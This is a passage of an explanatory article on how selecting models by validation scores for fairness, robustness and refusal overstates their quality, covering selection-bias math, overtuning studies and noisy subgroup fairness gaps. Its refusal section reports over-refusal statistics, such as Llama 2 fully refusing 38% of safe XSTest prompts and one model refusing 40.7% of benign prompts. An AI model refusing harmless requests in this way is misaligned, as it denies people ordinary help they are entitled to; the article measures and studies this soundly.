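# Overfitting model selection to validation fairness and safety metrics

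## How models are chosen by fairness and safety scores

In model selection, a developer who has trained several versions of a model decides which one to keep. Usually the developer scores every version on data that none of them trained on and keeps the one with the best score. For a long time that score was nearly always accuracy, but developers now also select on how evenly a model treats different groups of people, how well it withstands tampered inputs, and whether it declines harmful requests without declining harmless ones. When there are many versions to compare, one may score best by chance on those particular data, or because it does well on the test but on little else. Its score then overstates how fair or safe it will be in use, and the developer has overfitted the selection to the validation metric.

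Companies sometimes run such a search for legal reasons. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 agreement between the lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to look for racial discrimination in Upstart's lending model. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a company may have to give up a discriminatory model if someone can show another that performs as well and discriminates less. The investigators avoided techniques that use race to alter a model's behaviour, because those carry their own legal risks. Instead, they built models on different combinations of input features, measured the racial disparity of each, and found one with less disparity. That model predicted somewhat worse, but the law firm argued that the difference was acceptable.

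### The data and the search loop

The procedure needs three separate sets of data. The model learns from the training set, and the developer compares candidates on the validation set. The developer doesn't use the fresh evaluation set, which most papers call the test set, until the choice is final. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that any use of this set during the search can make the final estimate too optimistic.

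Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters. The developer chooses the hyperparameters beforehand, such as the type of model, its size, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). A configuration is one complete set of such choices, including the data mix, the random seed and, for a language model, the prompt. Each configuration yields one candidate model.

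The search is a loop. Propose a configuration, train it, score the candidate on the validation set, write the score down, propose another. After K rounds the developer keeps

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K\}} S_{\text{val}}(\lambda),$$

where λ stands for a configuration and S_val for its validation score. There is generally no formula that leads from λ to the score, so the only way to learn what a configuration is worth is to train it and look. Grid search tries every combination from a list, and random search draws combinations blindly. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and proposes whatever that model predicts will do well. The proposer can also be an AI agent, like the coding agent that Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had write about 100 versions of the code around a language model for each task, scoring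 them on 50 examples.

### Fairness scores, worked on one table

Take a lender whose model approves or declines applicants, and a validation set of 250 people from two groups. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, declined | Would default, approved | Would default, declined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 24 | 16 | 64 | 200 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 3 | 27 | 50 |

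Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and G for the group. The **demographic parity difference** compares approval rates and ignores who would repay:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)| = |112/200 - 16/50| = 0.24.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could bring the difference to zero by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as the approval rates match. Second, a perfectly accurate model would fail to meet demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. On this table, it would approve exactly the people who repay, 60% of A and 40% of B, for a difference of 0.20.

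Their alternative, equal opportunity, asks that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The **true positive rate gap** measures the departure from it:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=1)| = |96/120 - 13/20| = 0.15.$$

**Equalized odds** is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates, which here means that people who would default have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups. The gap in false positive rates is |16/80 − 3/30| = 0.10. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn combines the two gaps by taking the larger, 0.15 (*Common fairness metrics*). *Software Engineering for Fairness* (Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used an average, which would give 0.125.

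The **worst-group score** drops the comparison and reports the lowest score that any group gets:

$$\min_{g} S_g.$$

With the true positive rate as S, the model scores 0.65. With accuracy as S, it scores 0.80 and shows no gap between the groups, because it is right about 160 of 200 people in A and 40 of 50 in B. A search can therefore select quite different models depending on which formula the developer uses.

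The worst-group score came into use because neural networks with high average accuracy can still do badly on some groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training directly against the worst group's loss did not help by itself. Adding stronger regularisation (a penalty or an early stop that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Penalty strength and stopping time are hyperparameters, so the results depend heavily on tuning. *Just Train Twice* (2021) found the same for methods that train without group labels. On two image datasets, worst-group test accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tuned for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. Selecting on a group score is therefore often necessary.

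These formulas describe populations, but a validation set is a sample. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because the quantities can be estimated very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That is reasonable for a definition, but in the table above, one more approval among the twenty people in B who would repay changes the gap from 0.15 to 0.10. Fairlearn illustrates its functions on 18 made-up cases in three groups, where the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the largest possible value. That value depends on just three cases, two negatives in one group that were both misclassified and a single negative in another that was classified correctly.

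### Robustness and refusal scores

*RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of cases that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, such as any change to an image too small to alter what it shows. Checking every perturbation is generally intractable, so evaluators run an attack that searches for perturbations that cause errors. The measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more failures.

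For language models, the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model declines. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

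Developers score models on both over-refusal, the rate at which they refuse benign prompts, and harmful compliance, the rate at which they answer toxic prompts unsafely. They need both scores because a model that refused everything would avoid harmful compliance but be useless. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032), so neither can substitute for the other. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts on one benchmark but also answered 11.7% of toxic prompts unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

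### Three ways to put the score into a search

A developer who cares about both accuracy and fairness has to choose a model using two scores. Suppose three candidates have these validation scores, with fairness on a scale from 0 to 1: X has accuracy 0.80 and fairness 0.60, Y has 0.76 and 0.70, and Z has 0.75 and 0.65.

A **weighted sum** adds the scores at a fixed exchange rate:

$$S(\lambda) = \alpha \cdot \text{performance}(\lambda) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{fairness}(\lambda).$$

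Y scores higher than X at α = 0.5 (0.73 to 0.70), but X scores higher at α = 0.8 (0.760 to 0.748). It is hard to know in advance how much weight to give each metric. Mukherjee and Tanjim weighted safety and accuracy equally and treated using 1,000 fewer tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) as equivalent to one percentage point of accuracy. They needed some such number, but another team might have picked a different one.

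With a **constraint**, the developer sets a limit on one score and picks the model that does best on the other within that limit. A fairness floor of 0.65 excludes X, and Y has the highest accuracy of the remaining models. Developers often take the limit from an outside source, such as the four-fifths rule, under which the lowest group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender above would fail, at 0.32 / 0.56 = 57%. The Fairlearn project objects that the rule is a piece of evidence in US employment law and has no validity elsewhere.

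A **Pareto front** is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on the other. Z is excluded because Y is better on both scores, and a person then chooses between X and Y. Recent systems that use Pareto fronts include *FairRF* (2026), an evolutionary search over the hyperparameters of random forests, and *SafeTune* (2026), which varies a language model's generation settings and system prompt to make answers less harmful while keeping them relevant.

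The three methods can also be used in sequence. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, scored synthetic CVs and wanted similar score distributions for men and women. They minimised a weighted sum of prediction error and the distance between the two distributions, running 50 trials for each of several weights. They took the Pareto front of the best models from these trials and discarded any whose error exceeded the fairness-blind model's by more than a set tolerance (10% or 30%, depending on the version of the CVs). From the rest, they chose the model with the smallest distance and tested it once on held-out data. These steps don't remove the noise in the validation scores, so a model can still reach the Pareto front or meet the error limit by luck.

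The candidates on a front may differ very little. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of two kinds of training data, harmful prompts with safe answers and harmless prompts that look harmful. They trained a language model on 15 mixes and scored each on 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless validation prompts. Three mixes are on the front. Converted from percentages into counts, the first gave 30 unsafe answers and 5 over-refusals, the second 22 and 7, and the third 21 and 8. The researchers chose the second, which has 1,200 examples of each kind, partly for its even balance. It gave one more unsafe answer and one fewer over-refusal than the third.

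A model trained on the chosen mix over-refused 1.4% of the validation prompts. After further tuning of the training settings, a model trained on the same mix over-refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of the prompts in five public tests. Those tests differ in difficulty, so overfitting may not explain the whole increase. But the harmless validation prompts came from the same rewriting pipeline as the harmless training prompts, so they were probably not a demanding test.

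### Fairness-aware hyperparameter search

Chakraborty and colleagues presented their 2019 study as the first to use hyperparameter search to make software fairer, and its results were mixed. On a census dataset, the search cut a logistic regression's gap in true positive rate between men and women from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also cut recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, from 0.42 to 0.04. Recall that low leaves little room for a large gap between groups.

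The better-known demonstration is *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), by Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Its main case was a model that screens bank account applications for fraud. The data covered more than 500,000 applications from six months, with about 99 honest applications for every fraudulent one. The paper measured performance as the share of frauds the model caught while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of honest applicants. It measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so a score of 100% means that honest applicants in every age group are equally likely to be wrongly rejected.

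They started from Hyperband, a search method that trains many configurations on a small slice of the data, drops the weaker ones and gives the survivors more. Their variant, FB-auto, ranks candidates by the weighted sum and resets the weight as it goes:

$$\alpha = 0.5 \cdot (\text{mean fairness} - \text{mean performance}) + 0.5.$$

If the candidates so far average 0.3 on fairness and 0.7 on performance, the weight on performance, α, falls to 0.3 and fairness gets the other 70%. This adjustment is meant to spare the developer from deciding how much performance to trade for fairness.

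Averaged over 15 runs, the models chosen by plain Hyperband caught 68.4% of frauds on held-out test data and had a fairness ratio of 35.2%. Those chosen by FB-auto caught 64.0% and had a ratio of 74.2%. This is the reported mean relative gain of 111% in fairness for a relative loss of 6% in performance. With Hyperband, the worst-treated age group was roughly 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly rejected as the best-treated group, compared with roughly 1.35 times with FB-auto. Random search, which also ignores fairness, reached a ratio of 45.0%, so FB-auto's relative gain over it was smaller, at 65%.

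The researchers repeated the exercise on three smaller public datasets. The fairness ratios, in percent, ran as follows from validation to test.

| Dataset | Hyperband, blind to fairness | FB-auto |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 32.3 → 35.2 | 68.1 → 74.2 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 53.5 → 54.1 | 94.7 → 90.9 |
| Donors Choose (school funding) | 28.7 → 35.0 | 98.2 → 86.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 45.4 → 51.2 | 95.8 → 90.0 |

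On the large bank dataset, the gain held up fully. On the other three, which are ten to a hundred times smaller, fairness fell between validation and test when the search had selected for it and rose when the search had not. This is what we would expect if part of each winner's score was luck, although a ratio that starts near its maximum of 100 also has little room to rise. The fairness-aware models still scored far higher on fairness than the models selected without regard to it on every test set.

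A gain of this kind may be luck on the sample. The falls on the small datasets suggest that some of it can be, but they don't show how much to expect from a given number of candidate models and a given number of people. The gain may also not hold for another population. A bank that chooses a model on six months of applications will use it on later applicants, whose ages, incomes and methods of fraud may differ. Finally, a model could score better without treating people any better, like the one that picked out almost nobody.

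## Why the best of many noisy scores is too good

A validation score is an estimate from a sample. Write the score of candidate k as

$$S_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where μ_k is the score that the candidate would get on unlimited data from the same population, and ε_k is the error that comes from having only a sample. If the developer fixed the candidate in advance, the error averages zero over repeated samples. The winner of a search is different, because a candidate can come first by being good or by being lucky, and most winners are some of each. The winner's error is therefore positive on average. That average is the selection bias, and it arises even when every single score is an unbiased estimate.

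### The largest of K errors

The calculation is simplest when all K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner is then just the candidate with the largest error, and the selection bias is the expected size of that error. For any positive number t,

$$e^{t\,E[\max_k \varepsilon_k]} \le E\left[e^{t \max_k \varepsilon_k}\right] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\left[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\right] = K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

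The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand one holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms, and choosing the t that gives the lowest limit, t = √(2 ln K)/σ, leaves

$$E[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The winning score is too good by roughly σ√(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. This approximation is too high when K is small. For four candidates it gives 1.67σ, but the exact value is 1.03σ, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

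| Candidates | Exact value (in σ) | √(2 ln K) | Overstatement if σ = 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.16 |

The last column is for models that are right 90% of the time and are scored on 10,000 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. With 100 such models, the best score will be about 90.75%, although every model's true accuracy is 90%.

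The size of the validation set affects the upward bias in the best score far more than the number of candidates does. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 adds only 0.4 points to this bias. Using a hundredth as many validation cases makes σ ten times larger, and the best of 100 models then looks about 7.5 points too good.

K is also easy to undercount. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods for filling in missing values, without realising that this is tuning too. If someone tries five ways of cleaning the data, then searches over 20 hyperparameter settings on the same validation set and reports only that search, they have made more comparisons than the report shows.

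### How much of a lead is real

In most searches the candidates do differ in quality. Suppose their true values are normally distributed around a mean m with variance τ². The expected true value of a candidate, given its score, is

$$E[\mu_k \mid S_k] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S_k - m).$$

The fraction is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the scores, and it is the share of a candidate's lead over the average that can be expected to be real. If the true accuracies of the 100 models above had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the same as the noise, the fraction would be one half. On average, the winner would score about 91.06% and have a true accuracy of about 90.53%, so it would be better than the average model, but by only half as much as its score suggested. If true accuracy had twice the standard deviation of the noise, four fifths of the lead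 would be real.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of prediction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the researchers scored every version on a small selection set and on held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true lead over the average of its rivals was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The predicted percentage was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It tended to be too high, because a few very bad rewrites increased the variance of true quality without making the good rewrites easier to tell apart.

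In full runs, the model kept the best-scoring rewrite in each round, for up to 20 rounds. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when scored on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Every round used the same questions, so these gaps reflect more than one round of selection.

### Errors that candidates share

The table above assumes independent errors, but developers normally score all candidates on the same cases. If those cases happen to be easy, every score goes up together. The error then has two parts,

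$$\varepsilon_k = c + \eta_k,$$

where c is the same for every candidate and η_k is the candidate's own. The shared part averages zero over repeated samples and has no effect on which candidate wins. Only the variation in η_k produces selection bias.

If any two equally accurate models differ in correctness on a share q of the n cases, the standard deviation of η is √(q/2n). Independent models with 90% accuracy would differ on 18% of cases, which gives the 0.3 points used above. Versions of one model that differ only in their settings make many of the same mistakes. If they differ on 4% of cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points, and the best of 100 looks about 0.35 points too good instead of 0.75.

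In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect with eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark as its true accuracy, then repeatedly drew small validation sets from those questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the top score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration got its own eight questions, for the same total of 64, the excess was 18.9 points. Part of that increase comes from having only eight questions per configuration, which makes each score 2.8 times noisier. The rest comes from giving the configurations different questions, so that an easy or hard set no longer shifts all their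 scores together.

They also found that the normal approximation can greatly overestimate the excess for scores near the top of the scale. For three sets of simple classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight cases each, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. A score can't go above 100%, so luck can't raise a very good model's score by much. The same limit applies to a refusal rate near 100%.

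In an ordinary hyperparameter search, the bias can be small. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own tool, which searched for the best model on a dataset within a minute. By mistake, it scored dozens of candidates on the test data and reported the highest score. This inflated the reported accuracy by only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what σ√(2 ln K) predicts. They attribute the difference to the candidates being scored on the same test cases. When they corrected the procedure, their tool's share of wins against rival tools fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Even the small selection bias accounted for 4.8 points of that fall, and most of the rest came from the tool using more computing time than its rivals.

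### Overstated scores and worse choices

In the example of 100 equally good models, the reported accuracy was wrong but the choice did no harm. A search can also leave the developer with a worse model than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines these problems separately, using errors, so lower is better. Let λ_t be the configuration that the search tries at step t, and let λ*_t be the configuration with the lowest validation error among the first t. Let val(λ) be a configuration's validation error and test(λ) the true error of the model it yields, which researchers estimate on a fresh evaluation set.

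**Meta-overfitting** is the gap between the front-runner's true error and its validation error:

$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*).$$

**Overtuning** is the amount by which the current front-runner is truly worse than the best front-runner up to that point:

$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

**Relative overtuning** divides that loss by the largest true improvement that any front-runner had made on the first configuration:

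$$\frac{\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

A value of 0 means the search lost none of its progress, 1 means it lost all of it, and anything above 1 means it ended with a worse model than the one it started from.

**Test regret** compares the front-runner with every configuration that the search tried, including those that never led:

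$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_s).$$

A search of four steps, with invented numbers, shows how they differ.

| Step | Validation error | True error | Front-runner after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | configuration 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | configuration 2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | configuration 2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 | configuration 4 |

The search selects configuration 4. Its meta-overfitting is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, so the developer would report an error that is 0.06 too low. Overtuning is zero because the last front-runner had the lowest true error of the three (0.32, 0.29 and 0.26). Each new front-runner was a real improvement, though the validation data exaggerated the gain. Test regret is 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02 because configuration 3 had the lowest true error but never led, as its validation error was higher than configuration 2's.

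If configuration 4 had a true error of 0.31, configuration 2 would have been the better choice, and overtuning would be 0.31 − 0.29 = 0.02. The search would have improved the true error by 0.03 and then lost 0.02 of that improvement, so relative overtuning would be 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67. If configuration 4 had a true error of 0.33, relative overtuning would be 0.04 / 0.03 = 1.33, and the developer would have done better to keep configuration 1.

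Overtuning can't happen without some meta-overfitting, because if the validation errors of all front-runners were exactly right, the search would never replace one with a worse configuration. But meta-overfitting doesn't always cause overtuning. If validation error is too low by the same amount for every configuration, the ranking is still correct.

A search that overtunes can still produce a better model than one that doesn't. Schneider and colleagues compare two developers. The first tries a single configuration, which has a true error of 0.35. The second tries ten and ends with a true error of 0.22, after passing through 0.20. Only the second search has overtuned, by 0.02, but its final error is 0.13 lower than the first's.

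### Early evidence that searches can go too far

Ng (1997) argued in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* that when the validation data are noisy and there are many candidates, a developer may do better to choose a candidate whose validation error is not the lowest. This is surprising because, if every score is equally noisy, the shrinkage formula keeps the candidates in the same order, so the top scorer remains the best choice. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true accuracies vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point. A candidate that scores 93% with a standard error of 2 points has an expected true accuracy of 90.6%. One that scores 92% with a standard error of 0.5 points has an expected true accuracy of 91.6%.

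Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates how many candidates a developer can compare before overfitting, and uses that estimate to select a candidate at a chosen percentile of validation error instead of the one with the lowest error. It consistently beat picking the lowest error in the one domain where Ng reported results. Schneider and colleagues note that it can be too cautious when there is little noise.

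Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that continued tuning can make a model worse. On 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each, they tuned a classifier step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, trains on all but one, scores the model on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the scores. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly.

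They found the same problem on 13 standard benchmarks. Their classifier judges how similar a new case is to the training cases. A simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would never do worse. In practice, the simple version had the lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one, because its extra settings gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version scored better on the validation criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

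Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance matters at least as much as unbiasedness in a score used for model selection. An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change which one scores highest, but large variation from sample to sample can, even if the score is correct on average.

They also measured how much a common shortcut distorts the reported result. Some researchers choose hyperparameters on all their data and then run cross-validation with those choices fixed, so every test case has already influenced the choice. The shortcut made error rates look lower on all 13 benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, compared with repeating the selection inside each round. The search involved only two hyperparameters, but the distortion was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

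### How often searches overtune

These experiments proved that overtuning is possible, but not how common it is. Schneider and colleagues estimated its frequency from seven published collections of search records that include both validation and test results. Three (FCNet, LCBench and PD1) cover neural networks, three (WDTB, TabZilla and TabRepo) cover many kinds of model on tabular data, and the last comes from an experiment by Nagler and colleagues (2024) on reshuffled data splits. The main analysis used configurations drawn at random or from a fixed grid, which the researchers could treat as a random search.

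About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. In 70%, relative overtuning was below 0.1, so the search lost less than a tenth of its best improvement. In about 10%, it was above 1, which the paper calls severe and which means the final model was worse than the first one the search tried.

The number of candidates alone is a poor guide to the risk of overtuning. FCNet had almost no overtuning, although each of its runs covered 62,208 configurations. In TabRepo and the Nagler data, each run covered at most a few hundred configurations, yet more than half the runs showed overtuning and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

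The percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no front-runner beat the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it is unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the 10% covers only searches in which some front-runner improved on the first configuration by at least that much. It also removes every run in which the first configuration had the best test score of the front-runners, and some of those must have ended with a worse model. The share of all searches that finish worse than they started could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

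The researchers also had to estimate true error from test data. They measured overtuning by comparing the final model's test error with the lowest among the front-runners, and the lowest of several noisy values tends to be too low. Some of the small amounts of overtuning may therefore come from noise in the test sets.

### What makes overtuning more or less likely

Schneider and colleagues could look more closely at the Nagler data because it included random searches for every combination of four learning algorithms, ten datasets, three sizes of training and validation data (500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases), three performance metrics and four ways of splitting the data. They analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each and describe the analysis as exploratory. With so many runs, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so the effect sizes matter more than the significance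 tests.

Longer searches were more likely to have overtuned. The odds of overtuning rose quickly at first, levelled off after about three quarters of the search and then dipped slightly.

With 5,000 cases instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower, and the overtuning that did occur was smaller.

Compared with a single split into training and validation data, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds by about 25%, and repeating it five times with different splits lowered them by about 38%. The repeated version requires training each configuration 25 times. Both methods also reduced meta-overfitting and test regret.

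The odds of overtuning were about twice as high for ROC AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) as for accuracy. They were about 25% higher for log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. But when a search did overtune, it lost the largest share of its progress under accuracy and the smallest under log loss. Across the other collections, log loss was generally the safer choice.

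Overtuning was more likely with flexible algorithms. The odds of overtuning with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those with Elastic Net, a linear model with few settings to tune.

Two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but they lost less when they did. HEBO also had lower test regret than random search, while the difference for SMAC3 was too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model inside such a program may smooth out some of the noise. This comparison covered only ROC AUC and 250 configurations per search.

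Stopping HEBO's search early, once further gains looked smaller than the noise, reduced overtuning. But the final model was worse almost as often as it was better, because some searches stopped before finding a good configuration.

A developer can reshuffle the data, drawing a new training–validation split for every configuration instead of using one split throughout. Over all settings, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely. For searches that used ROC AUC and a single training–validation split, however, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to truly better models. In the same searches, meta-overfitting, the gap between validation and test scores, rose by 0.055. Because each candidate was scored on a different validation set, the winner's score was more inflated, but no single unlucky split could distort the whole search. A developer who judged reshuffling by this gap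 would have rejected a method that chose better models.

Setting aside extra data just to choose among the final candidates leaves less data for the search itself. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, covering 118 datasets, in which this loss of search data made the chosen models worse. They regard repeated cross-validation as a simple and effective defence against overfitting where it is feasible.

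All of these runs selected for predictive performance, using measures such as accuracy, log loss or squared error. None selected for fairness, robustness or refusal, so the 60% and 10% figures can't be taken as estimates for searches that do. A fairness score often depends on a small subgroup of the validation set. Since overtuning was more of a risk with less data, these results suggest that selecting on fairness would carry more risk than selecting on accuracy.

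## Why small subgroups make fairness scores unreliable

A fairness score can depend on far fewer people than the validation set contains. Suppose a lender validates its models on 10,000 applicants. One subgroup makes up 2% of them, or 200 people, and 40 of those would repay. A model's true positive rate for the subgroup is the share of those 40 people it approves.

The gap between this subgroup and the majority is hardly more certain. If the majority includes 4,000 people who would repay, and the model approves 80% of such people in both groups, the squared standard error of the gap is

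$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{4000} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40} = 0.00004 + 0.004.$$

The estimated gap has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, whereas a rate of 80% measured on all 10,000 applicants would have a standard error of 0.4 points. The 40 people account for 99% of the variance in the estimated gap, so doubling the number of majority applicants would barely reduce its error. The effective sample size of a fairness score is therefore close to the size of its smallest cell, where a cell is a set of people who share a subgroup and, if the formula uses it, an outcome.

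### Two opposite errors from the same 40 people

For simplicity, this example assumes the majority's true positive rate is known to be 80%. A model with no disparity would approve 32 of the 40 on average, but the actual number will usually be a few higher or lower by chance. The table gives exact binomial values for this model and for two that disadvantage the subgroup.

| Subgroup's true rate | True gap | Average measured gap | Chance of measuring exactly zero |
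|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 points | 5.0 points | 15.6% |
| 75% | 5 points | 6.7 points | 11.8% |
| 70% | 10 points | 10.5 points | 5.6% |

Noise inflates the measured disparity of a single model, most of all when the model is fair. Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap from many candidates has the opposite effect. If a developer trains 100 independent models that all have a true gap of 10 points, five or six will probably have a measured gap of exactly zero. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one will, in which case the developer will select a model that appears perfectly equal.

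A measured gap of zero is weak evidence of fairness here, because a fair model is only 2.8 times as likely to produce one as a model with a true 10-point gap. If 90 of the 100 candidates had a true 10-point gap and 10 had none, about three quarters of the models with a measured gap of zero would be unfair.

Real candidates are not independent, because the developer scores them all on the same 40 people. An error that all candidates share doesn't change which one has the highest accuracy, but it can change which one has the smallest gap. Suppose the 40 happen to be easy cases, so that every model's measured rate is 5 points above its true rate. A model with a true rate of 75%, and so a true gap of 5 points, then shows no gap, while a fair model shows a gap of 5 points and loses. The search picks the wrong model because it looks for the gap closest to zero, not the highest rate.

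A search on the worst-group score often selects for the subgroup's true positive rate. Doing so avoids this problem but is still subject to selection bias. Among 100 independent models with an actual true positive rate of 80%, the highest rate measured on 40 people would be about 94%.

*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues, 2023) shows how unstable gaps between groups can be. The researchers trained 200 language models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. In most samples the models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but in some of the smaller samples the gap reversed. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, of whom only about 15 would have been in the test portion. Some of the instability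 must also come from the models, since each had a different training set.

The researchers found the gap in selection rates (demographic parity) much more stable than the gap in true positive rates, and recommend it for small samples. Their reasoning is partly sound, because demographic parity uses everyone in the group, whatever their true occupation. But in the smallest samples, the models labelled only 41 of about 3,000 test biographies as surgeons. A rate near 1% varies little in absolute terms, so a stable gap between two such rates may still be a poor guide to relative treatment. Demographic parity also doesn't measure how often the models miss actual surgeons, so a developer who cares about those errors can't simply use it in place of the true positive rate gap.

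### Why measured disparity is too high on average

The inflation in the table affects most measures of disparity. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six formulas that combine group scores into one number, including the difference between the highest and lowest scores and the average distance from the mean. All six gave values that were too high on average.

Write Y_k for the measured score of group k, μ_k for its true score, and a bar for the average over groups. Each Y_k is right on average, so positive and negative errors would cancel if we averaged Y_k minus the mean over many samples. Taking the absolute value stops them from cancelling, because a group that scores too high by luck and a group that scores too low both add to the disparity. In symbols,

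$$E\,|Y_k - \bar{Y}| \ge |E[Y_k - \bar{Y}]| = |\mu_k - \bar{\mu}|.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it shows the direction of the bias but not its size. For the variance between groups, the size is known exactly. If there are K groups, and σ_k is the standard error of group k's score, then

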